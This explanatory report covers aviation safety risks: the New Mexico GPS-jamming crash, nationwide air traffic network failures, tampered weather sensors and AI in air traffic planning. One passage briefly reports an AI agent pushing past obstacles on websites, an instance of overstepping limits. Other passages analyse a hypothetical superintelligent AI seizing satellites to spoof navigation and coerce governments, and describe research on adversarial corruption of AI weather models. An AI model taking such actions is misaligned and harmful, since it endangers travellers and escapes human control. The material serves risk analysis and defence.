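The NTSB, the federal body that investigates accidents, describes what happened in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). Minutes after take-off, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet too high, and the pilot replied that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller asked for the jamming to stop, and about six minutes later the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal. Three other aircraft had also lost GPS, and the controller had to help one of them find a ground beacon.

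The air ambulance crew had first asked for a satellite-guided approach, then switched to the instrument landing system. The controller sent them north to line up for it. At 00:08, still about 31 miles from the airport, they reported seeing Ruidoso and offered to land by eye, and the controller agreed. The crew turned towards the airport on a moonless night, with the Capitan Mountains between them and the runway. At about 00:10 a supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. About five minutes later the aircraft hit the mountains near the summit, and everyone on board died.

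The NTSB has confirmed the jamming and the crew's report of losing GPS, but it has not said what caused the crash. The investigation was still open in late September, according to *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026).

Others have gone further than the evidence allows. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says the NTSB has concluded that jamming was a factor, which it has not. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from AOPA, an association of private pilots, calls the crash apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. That assumes the outcome of the inquiry and leaves out the Azerbaijani crash. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) is more careful. It says only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation, not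 that it led to the crash.

The jamming could have mattered in two ways. The crew changed their plan because they lost GPS, and the new route put high ground between them and the runway. GPS was also being jammed again during the last five minutes, when a working terrain warning system might have saved them. The NTSB's report does not establish whether it was working.

Other facts point away from jamming as the cause. GPS had apparently returned by the time the crew chose to land by eye. The night was clear but very dark. The airport's weather station was out of service, so the crew had no local air pressure reading for setting their altimeter, and neither instrument approach was permitted without one. A tracking device on board kept logging GPS positions until the end of the flight, so the jamming did not block every receiver on the aircraft.

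The crew's briefing included the jamming warning, but AOPA says it is unclear whether they had taken it in, because they had less than an hour between the call and take-off.

### How dangerous is it?

Experts disagree about how much this threatens flight safety. OPSGROUP's workgroup called the effect "extremely significant", and about 70% of the nearly 2,000 crew members who answered its survey rated their concern as very high or extreme. They chose to take part, so they may be more worried than other crews. EASA decided in July 2026 that the problem did not amount to an unsafe condition requiring binding orders, but it left open the option of issuing them. Ron Hay, who heads an international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that passengers need not worry about safety, but also that "the true danger" is that false warnings are becoming normal to pilots.

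The two crashes fit a view somewhere between these. Hundreds of flights a day meet interference and land safely because crews have other ways to navigate. In the two fatal cases, fog at Grozny and darkness over mountains in New Mexico had already limited the crews' options. Interference seems to kill only when it coincides with another problem, so it rarely causes deaths, but the risk is still hard to dismiss.

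### What would an AI add?

Jamming a radio signal requires a physical transmitter, so an AI would need a person to operate one or access to one that a computer controls. It could also break into a computer that handles position data and falsify the data there, but that would be ordinary hacking and would affect only the systems it reached.

An AI would probably help someone who already has a transmitter mainly with coordination. Present interference ignores the weather and where airliners are. An attacker who wanted to harm flights would consider both, and an AI could help with that, but deceiving one chosen aircraft in flight is much harder than disturbing a whole region.

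An AI could also cause interference by mistake. In New Mexico, people decided by telephone when the jamming should stop and when it could resume. If a military range gave that job to an AI agent and told it to finish the tests on time, the agent might treat "cleared for a visual approach" as proof that an aircraft no longer needed GPS. The people in New Mexico may have reasoned similarly, so even an ordinary AI with no hostile intent could make this mistake.

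### What if an AI controlled satellites?

In one scenario discussed as an extreme AI risk, a superintelligent AI (one far better than people at every kind of mental work) takes over at least several hundred commercial satellites. About 15,800 active satellites were in orbit in May 2026. In this scenario, the AI has no robots, factories or human helpers on the ground, and it cannot take over well-protected military satellites.

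At first the AI stays hidden, using satellite images to watch governments and to make money on financial markets. It then puts private pressure on officials. If that fails, it turns to open disruption, including spoofing satellite navigation over chosen regions so that airlines have to stop flying there. It offers to end the interference for governments that give in.

In the scenario, the AI could cause wide disruption for a time but could not gain lasting control. Once it used the satellites openly, their operators could see which ones it held and shut down or repair the ground stations that command them. The United States, China, Russia and India have also shown that they can destroy satellites. The AI could not replace lost satellites, while people on the ground could switch to other equipment, sometimes within hours and sometimes over weeks. Aircraft could navigate by ground beacons or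 stop flying, as American airliners did for days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The argument about recovery is persuasive as far as it goes, but the scenario does not explain how the AI would fake GPS signals. The US military owns GPS, and in the scenario the AI cannot reach US military satellites. Most commercial satellites are not built to transmit on GPS frequencies, so controlling hundreds of them would not by itself let the AI fake a GPS signal. It would need to break into the military system or find satellites with suitable transmitters.

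The scenario may also be too optimistic, because it confines the AI to space. An AI able to seize hundreds of satellites could presumably also attack computers on the ground, including some that people would use as backups. Recovery would then take longer, and nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

The scenario also puts the damage at about $1 billion for each day that the United States is without GPS. The figure comes from a 2019 study by RTI International, a research institute, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The study estimated that a 30-day outage would cost $16 billion to $45 billion, depending on the season, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a day. Shipping accounted for $5.1 billion to $14.7 billion of the total. The scenario estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $9.6 billion a day, and concludes from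 this comparison that the country could bear the cost of an outage.

A billion dollars a day is therefore closer to the middle of RTI's range than to a maximum. The figure covers the whole economy, so it cannot show what airlines would lose. It is also an estimate for losing the signal, and a false signal that people kept trusting might do quite different damage. A British estimate from 2023 put the loss from seven days without satellite navigation at £7.64 billion. That is more per day than the American figure, even though Britain's economy is much smaller, so the two estimates give only a rough sense of scale.

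## What happens when air traffic or airport computers fail?

Past computer failures are the best evidence of what a failure caused by AI would look like, because controllers who lose their radios have much the same problem at first, whatever the cause. Four recent failures affected the network that carries radio and radar, and the systems that handle preflight notices to pilots, flight plans, and check-in.

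### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

A controller at a regional centre may be talking to a pilot hundreds of miles away. The controller's voice travels over ground lines to a radio transmitter nearer the aircraft, and radar data comes back over similar lines. In the United States, these lines belong to a network called FTI, which L3Harris has run for the FAA since 2002. L3Harris is replacing the network's copper wires with optical fibre and installing a new Juniper Networks device at each site to translate between the older and newer parts of the network.

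One of these sites is a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. On 1 December, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a preliminary account of what happened there, which FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes at length. An L3Harris technician first tried to install the device on 21 October, but failed and suspended the work. When he tried again on 13 November, the device could not configure itself properly because the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line across the network.

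The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That would be a minor load for modern equipment, according to TechRadar's *The US grounded all domestic flights for four hours*, but it overwhelmed the FAA's older routers. A second Juniper device, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres and at several facilities that handle aircraft near airports. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the trouble at times affected controllers' main and backup lines together.

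Staff at the Indianapolis centre noticed the problem first. In The New Indian Express' *US flight disruption*, Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, called it a rolling outage, meaning one that can hit centres unpredictably. That probably helps explain why the FAA stopped departures everywhere, since it could not be sure which centre would lose its radios next.

The instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15, four hours and 21 minutes later. Some news reports give the length as nearly five hours, perhaps measured from the first signs of trouble.

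About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said there was never a complete blackout. That was true nationally, but the failure may have been much worse for some controllers. In a recording described in AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*, a controller at the Chicago centre said they had "lost all frequencies and automation for handoffs and strips". A handoff passes a flight from one controller to the next, and strips are the records controllers keep of each flight.

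Chokshi explains in *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* that crews and controllers had other ways to communicate, including emergency frequencies, text messages and, on many airliners, satellite links. Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders. It does not use the ground network, so the failure did not affect it.

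Finding the source took hours. An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado, and L3Harris then blocked traffic from both sites, which stabilised the network. As a precaution, technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

### Why the cancellation counts differ

Published counts of cancellations for that Friday vary widely. AviationPros gave about 900, and Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) gave 5,000 as of 8 p.m. Some counts date from before the ground stop ended, when airlines were still cancelling flights.

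The FAA's total was 12,462, and Hindustan Times' *FAA administrator Bryan Bedford says nationwide ground stop for ‘the right reasons’* reports Bedford's rough breakdown of it. Airlines and private operators had planned 50,000 flights that day, and about 30,000 had already landed or were in the air when the ground stop began. Of the remaining 20,000, about 8,000 eventually flew and 12,000 did not.

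The flight-tracking site FlightAware counted only 9,132 cancellations. Most of the gap between this and the FAA's total comes from private flights, which Bedford put at about 3,000. According to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026), major airlines accounted for 9,082 of the FAA's total. That is very close to FlightAware's number. Both totals include some flights that operators cancelled for other reasons.

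Airlines cancelled more than 6,600 flights on Saturday, well above the 4,000 to 5,000 that Bedford had expected, and just over 1,300 on Sunday. The three-day total is about 17,000 using FlightAware's figure for Friday and more than 20,000 using the FAA's. The widely quoted total is 18,000. Sunday's cancellation rate was 5.2%, compared with an average of 3.4% before the ground stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026), so about two thirds of that day's cancellations would probably have happened anyway.

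The reported figure of 1.5 million affected passengers is also inexact. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* attributes it to Cirium, an aviation data firm, which estimated how many people were booked on flights due to leave after 4 p.m. on Friday. Some of those flights did leave, and the estimate excludes passengers whose flights airlines cancelled over the weekend.

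The diversions help explain why a four-hour stop caused trouble for three days. Cirium counted 827 diverted flights by 7:05 p.m. on Friday, 670 of which had returned to the airport they came from. Aircraft and crews were then in the wrong places for Saturday's flights. Many large airports said they could take no more diversions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of US flights canceled, delayed as air travel system recovers* (2026). On Saturday, United and Delta each had to hold some of their flights because of congestion and a shortage of gates.

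### Who caused the November failure?

The companies and officials involved disagree about whose mistake it was. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, says its device worked as the installer had configured it. According to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, HPE's chief executive denies that the device was a router and calls it a "Circuit to Packet platform".

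Cisco, which made the older routers, found in its own analysis that L3Harris had put Juniper devices with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, although they are better suited to the centre. It also found that L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the failure. Duffy and Cisco both say the two brands can work together if properly integrated, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

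Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that "this was our vendor's error" and blamed the way L3Harris had configured the device. Bedford put more weight on the faulty fibre line and the forced installation. He also said the episode had exposed a design flaw, which the FAA had taken steps to fix, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

None of these parties is neutral. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million for the network in fiscal year 2026. HPE has a product to defend, and Cisco made the routers that could not handle the flood. Duffy and Bedford are asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, and a failure of old equipment supports their case.

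Their accounts are mostly compatible, though. A fault in the line could have upset the device, its settings and position could have let the messages spread, the old routers could have failed under the load, and poor monitoring could have delayed the repair. The disagreement is over which of these problems someone should have prevented. L3Harris said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software change, and HPE said nobody had asked it for one. Both statements can be true, because L3Harris had asked Cisco, according to people familiar with the matter.

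L3Harris had installed the Amarillo device about three weeks earlier, and it was still unknown in mid-November why the device began flooding the network during the work in Arkansas, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. One technician's mistake in El Dorado cannot fully account for it, which suggests that the two devices shared a weakness in their settings or that the network had one. Testing had not revealed any such weakness, although the FAA said it had tested the device for a year, and 68 earlier installations had gone well, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*.

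Something similar had happened in November 2009, when a router upgrade by a company that later became part of L3Harris disrupted air traffic and caused hundreds of delays and cancellations. The FAA found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

The investigation continues. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to examine L3Harris's management of the network and the FAA's oversight of the company. He says L3Harris has withheld its logs from the day of the failure. L3Harris says FAA officials began reading them at its headquarters on 14 November.

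### The US notice system, January 2023

The previous nationwide ground stop, on 11 January 2023, began when the database of notices to pilots failed. Contract workers had accidentally deleted files while trying to resynchronize the main database and its backup.

Aircraft in the air could keep flying because their crews had read the notices before departure. But other crews might have taken off without knowing about a new hazard, so the FAA paused departures to "validate the integrity of flight and safety information", according to its announcement, quoted by TheBlaze. The ground stop lasted less than two hours, but AVweb reports that the disruption led to thousands of delays and cancellations.

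The FAA faced doubtful data here as well as a stopped system, and it grounded flights as a precaution while it checked. It could do so because it knew something had gone wrong. The FAA moved the notice system to cloud computers in April 2026 and is replacing the old one in stages.

### UK flight-plan processing, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in much of Britain, a single flight plan stopped the computer that prepares flight plans for controllers at NATS. An independent panel reviewed the failure for the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, and published its final report in November 2024.

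The flight plan, for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris across UK airspace, broke no rules. It included two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it matched the code to Devils Lake. On the resulting route, the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

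The software was built to shut down in such a case rather than pass controllers a flight plan that might be wrong. The backup then took over, but it ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. This was a clear example of a common-cause failure. A second copy of a program protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program.

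Controllers still had radar and radio, and NATS had about four hours of stored flight data. After that, staff would have to enter flight plans by hand, which is far slower, so NATS limited the number of flights. The repair took longer than necessary because an on-call engineer could not restart the system remotely and had to travel to the site, and because nobody contacted the software's supplier for more than four hours. The system was running again about six hours after it failed, and NATS lifted its last restrictions that evening. The review found that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys and estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

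### Check-in software, September 2025

Only one of the four failures, the ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace, was deliberate. Collins supplies MUSE, software that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. On the night of 19 September 2025, criminals disabled it at several European airports.

Staff went back to handwritten boarding passes and baggage labels, or used laptops. Brussels Airport, among the worst affected, asked airlines to cancel about half of the following Monday's departures because Collins had not yet delivered a secure version of the software. British police arrested a man in his forties and released him on bail. Some airports needed a week or more to return to normal.

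The software had no connection to air traffic control, so the attack did not directly endanger aircraft in flight. It spread because many airports had bought the same product, which none of them could repair on their own.

### The four failures compared

| Failure | Trigger | Spread | Effect on safety | Delay | Time to recover | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio and radar network, November 2026 | New device forced into service on a faulty line | 17 of 22 regional centres | Radio and radar unreliable; about 3,500 aircraft landed safely | 12,462 cancellations on the first day (FAA count) | Over 4 hours for the network; about 3 days for airlines | No sign of it |
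| US notices to pilots, January 2023 | Contract workers deleted files | Departures nationwide | Little for aircraft already in the air | Thousands of flights delayed or cancelled | Overnight outage, then a ground stop of under 2 hours | No |
| UK flight plans, August 2023 | One valid flight plan | All UK airspace | Little; radar and radio still worked | Over 700,000 passengers | About 6 hours for the system; days for airlines | No |
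| Collins check-in software, September 2025 | Ransomware | Several European airports | None in the air | About half of one day's departures at Brussels, and delays elsewhere | Several days; a week or more at some airports | Yes |

In all four cases, flights stopped or slowed and aircraft stayed safe, but at a large cost to airlines and passengers. The November failure was the most dangerous because it affected controllers' ability to see and talk to aircraft already in flight. The other three mostly affected work done before take-off, when aircraft can wait.

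The 3,500 safe landings in November are weak evidence that the failure added little risk. Airlines have roughly one accident per million flights, so even if the failure had made flying a hundred times more dangerous, there would still have been about a 70% chance that every aircraft landed without an accident. The better reason for confidence is that several protections, such as TCAS and the pilots' own instruments, did not depend on the failed network.

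The danger to people also shrinks with time. Once departures stop, the number of aircraft in the air keeps falling, and most domestic flights have landed within a few hours. After that, a failure can continue for days and cost a great deal of money while putting very few people at risk. The danger from an AI that shut down the same network would be limited in the same way, provided that controllers noticed and could still order a ground stop.

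### Would a deliberate failure go the same way?

Three of the four failures were accidents that nobody was trying to make worse. An intelligent adversary, whether a person using AI or an AI acting on its own, could choose when to strike, hit several systems at once or corrupt data without anyone noticing. Each of these possibilities weakens the argument from past failures, some more than others.

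Better timing of an attack would mainly increase its cost. Accidents have already happened at bad times, such as a busy Friday afternoon in the United States and a holiday in Britain. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, Duffy said his department allowed the work in El Dorado at that hour because it expected such a remote site to have little or no effect on the wider system. An adversary could do more harm by waiting for storms or until a backup was already in use.

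The second of these has happened by accident. In September 2026, L3Harris moved a Philadelphia air traffic facility onto a backup fibre line to investigate error messages on the main one. A day later, a railway contractor in New Jersey accidentally cut the backup (Shepardson, 2026, *US FAA says error messages in telecommunications circuit prompted shift to backup*). The failure disrupted thousands of flights along the East Coast. The FAA ordered a ground stop across airports in the Northeast (FOX 5 Atlanta, 2026, *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights*), so the result was mainly delays.

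An attack on several systems at once would be more serious. In Britain and Arkansas, a main system and its backup failed together, but other kinds of protection remained. In November, aircraft still had satellite navigation while the radios were failing. If GPS had been jammed over the same region, some crews would have needed headings from controllers who could not reliably speak to them. No past failure shows how well that would go. Such an attack would be hard to arrange, since the attacker would need both access to the network and transmitters on the ground. AI might make it easier to get into the network, because hundreds of agents can work in parallel, as they did at Hugging Face.

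Past failures offer the least reassurance about faults that corrupt data without stopping anything. All four were obvious within hours, which is partly why they are well known, and a less visible fault might never appear on a list like this. In November, Duffy said the routers had produced inconsistent data, which led officials to stop departures. They would have had no such warning if the data had been false but consistent. The British software shut down because the route it had calculated was impossible, and a wrong but possible route might have reached controllers. Spoofed satellite signals are better evidence of this danger, because some crews have trusted false positions for a time.

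A deliberate failure would probably also last longer. In November the flood stopped once L3Harris had blocked two sites, but an intruder who still had access could start it again somewhere else. The people repairing the system would have to find every way in and check that their backups were clean. The ransomware attack took the longest of the four to fix, which is consistent with this, but one case is weak evidence, and check-in software is less urgent to restore than radar.

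The November failure is a closer match for an AI that makes a mistake while doing authorised work. The technician had permission to be there, met an obstacle and pushed past it, much as Anthropic found Claude doing on websites. An AI agent configuring network devices could make the same error on a larger scale. A technician has to travel from site to site. There were 3,648 routers due for conversion, and only 69 of the new devices were operational by mid-November, according to CNA's *FAA pauses Juniper router deployment after grounding US flights*. An agent with remote access might send one bad setting to all of them within minutes, and blocking two sites would then not be enough to stop the flood.

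## Could false weather data endanger flights?

Ordinary errors in weather information have endangered flights. In June 2013, fog that forecasters had not predicted settled on Adelaide, Australia. Two Boeing 737s diverted to Mildura, where better weather was expected, but found fog there too. Both landed in it, one with less fuel than its required reserve. Someone able to falsify weather data could try to create the same situation deliberately by hiding bad weather at both a flight's destination and its alternate, or backup, airport.

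### How weather information reaches a flight

A forecast starts with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million of them a day, and about 60 million are available for its main forecast system after quality checks, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). Most come from around 90 satellite instruments. Measurements from the ground and from aircraft help staff notice when a satellite instrument is reading too high or too low.

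Computers then combine the observations with a recent short-range forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and the result the analysis. A forecast model starts from the analysis and calculates how the atmosphere will change.

The two centres that supply weather forecasts to airlines worldwide belong to NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, and Britain's Met Office. They forecast turbulence, icing and storm cloud up to two days ahead, and wind up to five days ahead, according to ICAO's *World Area Forecast System Gridded data sets*. In the United States, NOAA's Aviation Weather Center also issues more detailed forecasts of icing and turbulence, which it upgraded in March 2026 (Merket, 2026, *New aviation weather system improves US air travel efficiency and safety*).

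Private suppliers often handle the last step. One of them, AVTECH, calculates the Met Office's forecast along each flight's exact path and sends it to the airline's planning software, the pilots' briefing and the aircraft's flight management computer, as the company explains in the Met Office's *Powering smarter flights with AVTECH*. This saves fuel, but it also means that the dispatcher, the pilots and the aircraft may all have the same wrong wind data, so comparing their figures would not reveal the error.

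Dispatchers use weather forecasts to choose a flight's route, fuel load and alternate airport. US airlines on domestic flights must load enough fuel to reach the destination, continue to the alternate if there is one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. Controllers allow fewer landings per hour when they expect low cloud or strong winds, and some traffic-planning software uses the same forecasts.

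### False readings at an airport

Pilots close to landing depend more on current readings than on forecasts. Altimeters work from air pressure, so a crew must set theirs to the pressure at the airport. In May 2022 a controller at Paris Charles de Gaulle mistakenly gave an Airbus A320 crew a figure 10 hectopascals too high. The aircraft descended about 280 feet too low and came within about six feet of the ground, short of the runway, before it climbed away. A falsified pressure reading could have the same effect.

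In April 2026, someone may have tampered with a thermometer at the same airport. On 15 April the temperature jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Polymarket, a betting site, used this one sensor to settle about $1.4 million in bets on the highest temperature in Paris on those two days.

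France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Online rumours that a hair dryer was used were unverified, according to Euronews (2026). The sensor stood beside a public road, behind a one-metre-high barrier and without camera surveillance, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Police had made no arrests by late April, and nothing suggests that an AI was involved.

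Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the jump, warned that mistakes in such data can be dangerous because crews and controllers use the data to plan take-offs and landings and to choose runways. This error was probably less dangerous than a reading five degrees too low would have been. Engines and wings perform worse in hot air, so a crew who believed the falsely high reading would have planned for a weaker take-off than they got.

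How the tampering was discovered is only partly reassuring. Members of Infoclimat, an amateur weather association, flagged both spikes, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). Hallali was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that depend on it. Few airports have gamblers and insurers checking their temperature readings, and even they might have missed a change of one degree.

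### How far weather services use AI

Until recently, official forecasts came from physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models instead learn patterns from decades of past weather. ECMWF (2025) started running its first AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. Since July 2025 it has also run a set of 51 AI forecasts from slightly different starting points, and the differences between them show how uncertain the outlook is.

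NOAA followed in December 2025 with three systems. One produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes using 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based model needs, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. A spokesperson said the AI models are meant to supplement the older ones, not replace them. Another system combines AI and physics-based forecasts and outperformed either kind alone in early tests (insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025).

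Aviation forecasts have changed less. The new American icing and turbulence forecasts use NOAA's HRRR model, according to AVweb's *NOAA Introduces Updated Icing and Turbulence Forecast*, and HRRR is physics-based. An AI model's error would more likely reach a flight through a forecaster who relied on the model or a private supplier who built a product on it.

AI weather models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with their data. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* explains that many models blur cold fronts and storm centres because their training rewards a safe average over a sharp prediction that might be slightly misplaced. An airport may have to change runways when a front passes and the wind shifts, so a blurred front is a practical problem even if the model is very accurate on average.

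Weather data could also be altered deliberately. Small changes to the starting conditions can grow in any weather model, but a physics-based model calculates how they grow from physical equations. A learned model may react strongly to a pattern of tiny changes that would never occur in nature, and its forecast is not guaranteed to make physical sense.

### Research on corrupted observations

In the most detailed test, reported in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tried to make Google's AI model GenCast wrongly forecast the weather in 100 large cities two days ahead. They capped the noise they added at 0.25% relative to the ordinary uncertainty in the analysis. They estimate that an attacker who controlled one of the roughly 100 satellites that supply ECMWF could add more than that.

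At the cap, the changes added an average of 30.7 metres per second of wind (about 60 knots), 24.6°C of heat or 221 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Producing a forecast of extreme weather took much less noise, about 0.08% for wind and temperature and under 0.05% for rain. The paper's abstract refers to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is easy to misread because the percentage in the experiments is the amount of noise added, and the team spread that noise across the whole global grid.

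The team could also hide real weather. They moved the forecast track of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans and removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan, which hit India and Bangladesh in 2020. Under conditions far better than any weather service would have, a statistical test for extra noise caught about 3% of the wind and temperature changes and 0.2% of the rain changes.

These results are striking, but they depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. One is that the attacker has a full copy of the model, which is realistic for now because many leading models are public. Without a copy, even 1,000 trial forecasts would take about 500 days if the service issued one every 12 hours. The team also edited the analysis directly, whereas someone controlling a satellite could alter only its raw observations, which assimilation then combines with observations from other sources. Weather services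 also keep issuing new forecasts, so a real attacker would have to keep the deception going.

Some of the false forecasts would also have looked odd to a person. When the team erased the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast, GenCast predicted 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea in midsummer. The experiments targeted rainfall and conditions near the ground but did not cover wind at cruising height, icing or fog, so their relevance to flights is indirect.

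Later studies suggest that other AI weather models share GenCast's weakness. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that random noise barely affected FourCastNet, an older AI model, but deliberately chosen changes shifted its forecasts substantially. The paper concedes that a meteorologist could easily spot the crude version of this attack, and it presents a subtler one that alters only temperature over one region. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) redirected the cyclone tracks predicted from GraphCast, another Google model. Both teams assumed full access to the forecast model.

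Deng and colleagues also consider an attacker who changes the forecast after the model has produced it. This looks easier for an AI agent because it requires only access to an ordinary server at a weather service or supplier, not a satellite. In 2014, intruders got into such systems at NOAA, compromising four websites and temporarily disrupting satellite images. Data went missing, but nobody is known to have falsified any.

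There are few good defences against false weather data. Imgrund and colleagues consider checking an AI model against a physics-based one whenever it predicts extreme weather. This would miss a storm that an attacker had hidden, because the AI model would not predict extreme weather and so trigger the check. Training models to resist altered data might help but would be very expensive, and using only trusted sources would make forecasts less accurate. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI models unless all the data can be trusted. This recommendation seems stronger than their evidence supports, because they tested one AI model on its own, while weather services run theirs alongside physics-based models.

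The risk may grow as AI takes over more of forecasting. ECMWF has built a prototype that forecasts directly from observations, within minutes of their arrival and without first producing an analysis (an estimate of the atmosphere's current state). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) lists real-time quality control among the remaining challenges. Imgrund and colleagues had warned that such a system would let an attacker work out directly which observations to change.

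### What would catch a false forecast?

The first protection is that forecasters look at several models. If one AI model predicts a hurricane over Leipzig and the others show a calm day, few people will believe it. However, AI models now in official use still start from a conventional analysis, according to ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, so a corrupted analysis could reach both an AI model and a physics-based one. The physics-based model might well react less, since the attacker would have tuned the changes to the AI, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this. Forecasts from a different weather service are a better check, although services use data from many of the same satellites.

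Forecasters can also compare a forecast with current conditions. A storm that is missing from the forecast will still appear on satellite images and ground radar. This check works best in the last few hours before a flight, when a hidden storm matters most.

Once airborne, a crew has evidence of its own. The aircraft's radar detects rain ahead, so pilots can steer around a storm that nobody forecast. It does not detect fog or clear-air turbulence, and pilots rely on reports from aircraft ahead to learn of the turbulence. The aircraft also measures the wind around it, and crews compare the remaining fuel with the plan during the flight.

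Fuel reserves cover large errors in wind forecasts. Seattle to New York is about 2,100 nautical miles. An airliner cruising at 460 knots with a forecast tailwind of 80 knots would take about 3 hours 53 minutes. With no wind, the flight would take about 41 minutes longer, which is within the 45-minute reserve. The crew would notice the missing tailwind in the first hour and could land early at any of dozens of airports, though they would have far fewer choices over an ocean.

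False weather data is most dangerous when it hides fog or low cloud at both the destination and the alternate, as at Adelaide and Mildura. To keep the crew from learning of the conditions en route, an attacker would have to falsify both the forecasts and the current airport reports, and hope that no pilot or controller at either airport mentioned the fog. This would be difficult, especially at a busy airport. A remote island with one runway and few flights would be more exposed.

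Inventing bad weather is easier than hiding real bad weather, because it doesn't depend on anyone missing the real conditions. A false forecast of storms over New York could delay hundreds of flights before anyone withdrew it, but the aircraft would be waiting safely on the ground.

### Could an AI change the weather itself?

Changing weather data is different from changing the weather, which no AI could do on any useful scale. A hurricane releases heat at well over a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity, far beyond the output of any machine an AI might take over. Cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground equipment release particles into clouds, can at best draw somewhat more rain or snow from existing clouds.

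An AI also could not get round this by making a small change and letting it grow. Imgrund and colleagues found the changes that worked by running a model repeatedly, but the real atmosphere can't be rerun, and nobody can measure it well enough to predict where a small push would lead.

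## What does AI already do in air traffic control, and how well?

In air traffic control today, AI forecasts congestion and suggests routes, and people decide whether to follow them. AI does not give instructions to aircraft. AI agents have attempted the controller's job in simulators. British instructors examined two of these agents, and the better one still failed on safety.

The main system in use is SMART, the FAA's planning tool. Former FAA airspace manager Michael McCormick says that no other country has a working equivalent, although the European body Eurocontrol is testing one (quoted in Ortutay and Funk, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026).

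### What SMART does

Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, builds SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. The contract also covers a larger platform called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). News reports often give the full sum as the price of SMART alone. The company had already sold similar software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers, whose dispatchers use it to plan routes.

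Controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute. Traffic managers look hours ahead and decide how many flights a region can take and which ones should go around it. SMART is for traffic managers. It uses its 200 or so data streams to predict where aircraft will be, how much traffic each area can handle, and where traffic will exceed that limit.

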